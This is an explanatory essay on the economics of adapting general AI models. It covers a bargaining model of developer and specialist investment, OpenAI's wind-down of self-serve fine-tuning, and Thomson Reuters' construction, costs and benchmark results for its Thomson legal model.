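In the version that Laufer and colleagues solve fully, revenue equals the model's final performance, f. The developer spends c₀g² to bring the model to performance g, and the specialist spends c₁(f − g)² to raise it from g to f. The developer gets a share δ of the revenue, and the specialist gets the rest. Laufer and colleagues start with the specialist's decision, which comes last, and work backward. The specialist improves the model until the next bit of performance would cost as much as the specialist's share of the revenue from it, which happens at f − g = (1 − δ)/(2c₁). The developer weighs its own cost and share in the same way and stops at g = δ/(2c₀).

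Suppose c₀ is 1 and c₁ is 0.5, so a given improvement costs the specialist half as much as the developer.

| Developer's share | General performance | Final performance and revenue | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1/3 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

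A developer with all the bargaining power would still take only two thirds. If it took everything, the specialist would add nothing and the developer's profit would fall from 0.33 to 0.25. Below two thirds, a higher share helps the developer and hurts the specialist, so the outcome depends on bargaining. Combined profit is largest when the developer takes one third, and the two earn equal profits when it takes 0.42.

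### Ten specialists and one shared layer

With several specialists, each negotiates its own share, and the developer invests according to the sum:

g = (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ)/(2c₀)

If ten specialists like the one in the table each give the developer a third of their revenue, the general model's performance rises from 0.17 to 1.67, and each specialist still adds 0.67 of its own. The general model then provides 71% of the performance in every field, up from 20% with one specialist. Each specialist's profit rises from 0.33 to 1.33 because the other nine also pay for the general model.

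This gives each firm a reason to let the others pay. If one of the ten bargains its share down to zero, its profit rises from 1.33 to 2.00. General performance falls by a tenth, which costs the other nine firms 1.00 in total and the developer 0.75. A developer has no reason to accept zero, but a smaller reduction would also raise that firm's profit and lower everyone else's. The largest customers are best placed to negotiate one.

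Customers fund a shared attribute, such as not inventing lab results, to the extent that it raises revenue in their fields and they share that revenue with the developer. The developer mostly leaves an attribute that pays off in only one field to the specialist. An attribute that raises nobody's revenue appears in neither profit formula, so it gets no money under any bargain. This is probably true of a patient's interest in hearing about other grounds for approval. Laufer and colleagues say that an account of what is best for society would have to include outsiders like this patient, but they don't develop one.

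The theory treats performance as a single number, so it can't represent a change that improves one attribute but worsens another. It also assumes that everyone knows everyone's costs and that customers pay by sharing revenue, whereas many AI customers pay by the token. Token fees work like a revenue share only if a firm uses the model more when it earns more from the model.

### When a firm adapts a model and when it doesn't

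Two conditions largely determine what a specialist firm does with a general model. The first is whether the firm's share of the revenue from the unchanged model exceeds the fixed cost of using it. The second is whether the firm's share of the revenue from a first small improvement exceeds the cost of making that improvement.

| Does using the unchanged model pay? | Does a first improvement pay? | What the firm does |
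|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Adapts the model ("contributor") |
| Yes | No | Uses it unchanged ("free-rider") |
| No | Yes | Adapts it if enough improvement would make it profitable, otherwise stays out |
| No | No | Stays out ("abstainer") |

Suppose a hospital keeps 60% of the value a model creates there. The unchanged model creates $10 million a year, so the hospital keeps $6 million. If installing and approving the model costs $4 million a year, the hospital gains $2 million a year by using it. A first improvement would add $100,000, of which the hospital keeps $60,000. The hospital will make this improvement if it costs $50,000 but not if it costs $80,000. If installing and approving the model costs $7 million a year instead, the hospital won't use it unless further improvements would bring in enough to cover the $1 million annual loss.

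The label "free-rider" is a little unfair to a firm that uses the model unchanged, because the firm still pays the developer its share, which helps fund the general model. A firm that stays out, or leaves to build on an open-weight model, contributes nothing to the developer.

A firm can also move from one row to another as general models improve. If a new general model already does most of what the firm used to train for, further fine-tuning is worth less and the firm may stop, leaving the developer with fewer fine-tuning customers.

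### OpenAI stops offering self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages.

| From | Who can start a new self-serve fine-tuning job |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organizations that had fine-tuned a model before |
| July 2, 2026 | Only those that had also used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| January 6, 2027 | Nobody |

Existing fine-tuned models keep working only as long as their base models do. OpenAI scheduled the fine-tuned versions of o4-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and two older models for removal on October 23, 2026.

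OpenAI gave no reason in its notice for ending fine-tuning, but said it was retiring the older base models to improve reliability and make it easier for customers to choose the right model. In a forum thread titled *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer suggested that OpenAI was ending fine-tuning because it needs the computing power for other things. In another thread, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a customer thought it might be saving money.

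Customers in the two threads object mostly to losing their investment and having fewer options. One customer with models based on GPT-4.1 mini asked whether the training would be "wasted money and compute". The same customer pointed out that OpenAI already offered only GPT-4.1 variants for supervised fine-tuning and only o4-mini for reinforcement learning. Another complained that OpenAI's remaining products leave no room for experiments. These are a few forum posts, so they don't show how most customers feel.

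A firm in this position keeps its examples and the text of its grader, and can use them to train another model, but it can't take the tuned parameters. OpenAI also scheduled its Evals platform, which customers used to test their models, to shut down on November 30, 2026. A firm that stored its tests only there would have to move them before it could check whether a replacement was as good.

Other companies still sell this kind of training. Reddit used Amazon's Nova Forge, which supplies saved versions of Amazon's Nova models and manages the computers for training them. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, says that Reddit's customized model missed fewer threats and replaced several moderation models. He links to a CNBC report from December 2025 that put the price of Nova Forge at $100,000 a year. That is little compared with the cost of building a training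 system, but Reddit depends on Amazon for the base model.

### Why Thomson Reuters built its own model

Thomson Reuters, which sells research tools and software to lawyers and accountants, released a language model called Thomson in August 2026. The company built Thomson from an open-weight model and uses it in CoCounsel, its AI assistant for legal work.

Kardos-Nyheim, who leads the company's research team, gives two reasons for building the model in *How we built Thomson* (2026). Customers were asking how much they would depend on another company's technology and prices, and what to do when no developer planned to build the ability they needed most. Economic theory similarly supports an exclusive agent when only one firm values an attribute.

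The company first tried light fine-tuning with LoRA. According to Lorica, the models got better at the tasks it trained them for and worse at others, which researchers call forgetting. Kardos-Nyheim cites a 2024 study by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, which found that models mainly lose the ability to follow instructions, not knowledge. That is a serious problem for a law firm, because a correct analysis in the wrong format or for the wrong jurisdiction still needs reworking.

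*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built the large version of Thomson from Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba that already had full post-training.

| Stage | What the researchers trained on | Share of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the model's values | Politically sensitive questions and a public set of principles | 0.1% |
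| Continued pretraining | 200 billion tokens, much of it the company's own content | 54% |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of better and worse answers | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning | More than 20 kinds of reward | 44% |

The company created a model called Snowdon with Imperial College London. In the first stage, they compared the original model's internal activity on prompts that drew slanted answers with its activity on neutral prompts, and edited its parameters to suppress the difference. Then they used preference tuning to favor answers that followed the Public AI Constitution, an openly developed set of principles.

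For continued pretraining, they chose 200 billion tokens from more than 19 trillion. About a third were original documents such as court decisions and news, a third were AI-written versions of those documents, and a third were general material to preserve what the model could already do. The training still damaged abilities from post-training. LoRA, slower learning and shorter runs all reduced the damage, but the model also learned less law. What worked was to train hard and then average the new parameters with the old ones:

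merged = λ·(parameters after) + (1 − λ)·(parameters before)

Merging worked best with strong training and a small λ, which keeps more of the old model. After the same amount of further training, these merged models scored higher on both legal and general tests than models without continued pretraining.

The researchers skipped supervised fine-tuning as a separate stage because it had caused rapid forgetting in earlier work. They used preference tuning instead, followed by reinforcement learning with rewards for legal reasoning, complete reports, accurate citations, safety and other qualities. A program checked some results, but an AI model scored most of them. In the smaller version of Thomson, the share of claims that the cited source supported rose from 47% to 65% during the first round of reinforcement learning. Uncited claims fell from 13% to 1% much sooner, since adding a citation is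 easier than finding one that supports the claim.

The reinforcement learning did not penalize moving away from the reference model, so the original developer was no longer a second principal at this stage. The earlier model still mattered as a starting point, especially for attributes that no reward covered.

### What improved and what got worse

Chen and colleagues tested the model before, during and after this work. Scores are percentages.

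| Test | Qwen3.5 | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 24 benchmarks | 73.0 | 73.6 | 78.5 |
| Harvey benchmark of legal work by AI agents | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 |
| Legal research reports | 87.3 | 78.4 | 88.9 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
| Safety under adversarial prompts | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |

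Thomson's average is one point below that of Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the comparison. But two of the 24 benchmarks, political neutrality and long documents, account for about half of Thomson's gain over Qwen. On legal research reports, where every model had the same tools, Thomson beat Qwen by only 1.6 points. Its gain on the Harvey benchmark, a public test that Thomson Reuters didn't write, is much larger.

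The company also had experts compare complete systems in more than 3,000 conversations, without telling them which system wrote which answer. The experts preferred Thomson overall to each of five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, clearly on legal questions and less consistently on general ones. Thomson could search the company's legal databases and Reuters news, while the other systems had the open web, so the comparison measures the databases as well as the model. A firm could give a rented model access to its own documents without training anything.

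Thomson's factuality score fell by 2.5 points and its robustness score by 6.4, although Chen and colleagues say that coding is the only area with mild forgetting. The robustness score combines two tests. One checks whether a model identifies when a legal question lacks the facts needed to answer it, and Thomson's score on this test rose from 52.7 to 57.9. The other checks whether a model refuses to rely on an overruled precedent when a user tells it to. If robustness is the plain average of the two, Thomson's score on the second test fell from about 81 to 63. The score had dropped to about 33 in Snowdon, so the later training recovered only part of the loss.

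This drop is a worrying side effect for a legal product, though the smaller version of Thomson improved on the same test, from about 42 to 53. The cause of the drop was not isolated. The company at least measures this attribute, so it can reward it the next time it trains a model.

The losses measured in Snowdon also depended on the choice of test. Chen and colleagues report that changing the model's values left its general ability within a point of where it started and reduced refusals of unsafe requests by only 0.8 points. On the broader tests in the table, safety under adversarial prompts fell by 17 points and the Harvey score by 14. The two sets of results aren't fully comparable, because Snowdon used step-by-step reasoning only in the second. Still, a firm that relied on the first set would have missed most of the losses.

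### What the $40 million paid for

The $40 million figure that has circulated on social media as the cost of Thomson comes from the company's announcement, in which Thomson Reuters (2026) says it invested that amount in talent and computing. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026) adds that the company spent the money over two years.

The final training run cost less than $450,000, or about 1% of the total. It used about 88,000 hours of processor time, at around $5 an hour. Most of the rest went into research, experiments and infrastructure that the company can reuse. At most three dozen engineers and scientists worked on the model.

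Changing the model's values was by far the cheapest part. The final steps took about 210 processor hours for the large model, or around $1,100 at the same rate, not counting the search for good settings or the experts who wrote examples. Political neutrality rose by 34 points. A firm that knows which inherited value it wants to change can apparently do so for very little money, although Snowdon's lower safety scores show that the change can have drawbacks beyond the training bill.

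The $40 million doesn't cover everything another firm would need. Thomson Reuters already had decades of legal material and, by Lorica's count, more than 3,000 legal and tax experts. Senior lawyers spent months writing detailed lists of what a good answer to a hard question must contain. Kardos-Nyheim argues that such content and expertise are scarcer than computing power. That view is convenient for a company that sells both, but the breakdown of costs supports it.

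Few firms could save enough in fees to justify such a budget. Even a customer that pays Anthropic $10 million a year would need four years to recover $40 million, not counting the cost of running its own model. A second firm could probably spend less, since Chen and colleagues have published their methods.

The firm also has to keep paying to retrain its model. Chen and colleagues started from a model roughly comparable to the best ones of November 2025, and after their training it outperformed models released as late as June 2026 on many tasks. They estimate that this equals up to seven months of progress. If general models keep improving at the same pace, a firm that trains once may lose its lead in less than a year. Thomson Reuters has changed its base model many times and plans to continue. Developing the current version took three months, and the company expects later rounds to be faster.

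### Cursor and C3 AI

Two software companies have taken a similar route, according to Lorica. One is Cursor, which makes a programming tool. It tested several open-weight models on coding knowledge and its own code, and chose Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor trains its model, Composer, in coding environments with tools like those in its product, so the training resembles the work Composer will do for customers. But Cursor had to build much of the training system itself.

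C3 AI, which sells AI software to businesses, organizes data with a private system that barely appears in public training text. General models given the relevant documents passed only 11% of C3's internal coding tests. Adding agents and tools raised the pass rate to about 60%, but each answer took around two minutes. C3 therefore trained its own model, Narwhal, for its internal coding language, documentation and customer support. A small team has repeated the training through five generations of open-weight models.

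Both companies also let customers use models from other developers, as does Thomson Reuters. Its own model, Thomson, handles only 5% to 10% of the AI processing in CoCounsel, mainly reviewing large collections of contracts. Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's models and some smaller ones handle the rest. So for most of CoCounsel's work, Thomson Reuters is still one of many customers sharing an agent.

### How exclusive is such a model?

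Thomson Reuters says that it "fully controls" its model, Thomson. The company chooses the training rewards and decides when to update the model, and no developer can retire the copy it runs. A firm that fine-tunes through OpenAI can choose rewards only within OpenAI's limits. It can't decide when the model is updated, and OpenAI can retire the model.

Chen and colleagues are more careful than the announcement, acknowledging that they have no control over the data behind the original model and that its architecture is hard to change later. They also used open-weight models from other developers to write training answers and to score the answers from Thomson's model, so some of the rewards may reflect another developer's choices.

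They expect this dependence to fade because Thomson Reuters could build each new version from its previous one. After a few rounds, they argue, it would hardly matter that the first came from Alibaba. But inherited habits don't necessarily fade with each round, especially if no training reward depends on them. This plan also conflicts with switching to better base models as they appear. Every switch brings in a new developer's pretraining, and the firm has to check for unwanted habits again.

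Switching also requires somebody to keep publishing good models. In the fine-tuning game, a developer that receives no share of anyone's revenue invests nothing in the general model. Companies that give away their models must have other reasons, such as selling computing services or attracting users to their paid products. A firm that relies on free models has little influence over how long companies will keep releasing them.

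Thomson is also a shared agent for the people who use it. Thomson Reuters is the only principal setting its rewards, but it sells CoCounsel to many law firms, and two of them may represent opposite sides of the same deal. Each firm can give CoCounsel its own instructions and documents. Unless Thomson Reuters trains a separate version for each, both get the same model, including any tendency to rely on an overruled precedent when a lawyer tells it to.
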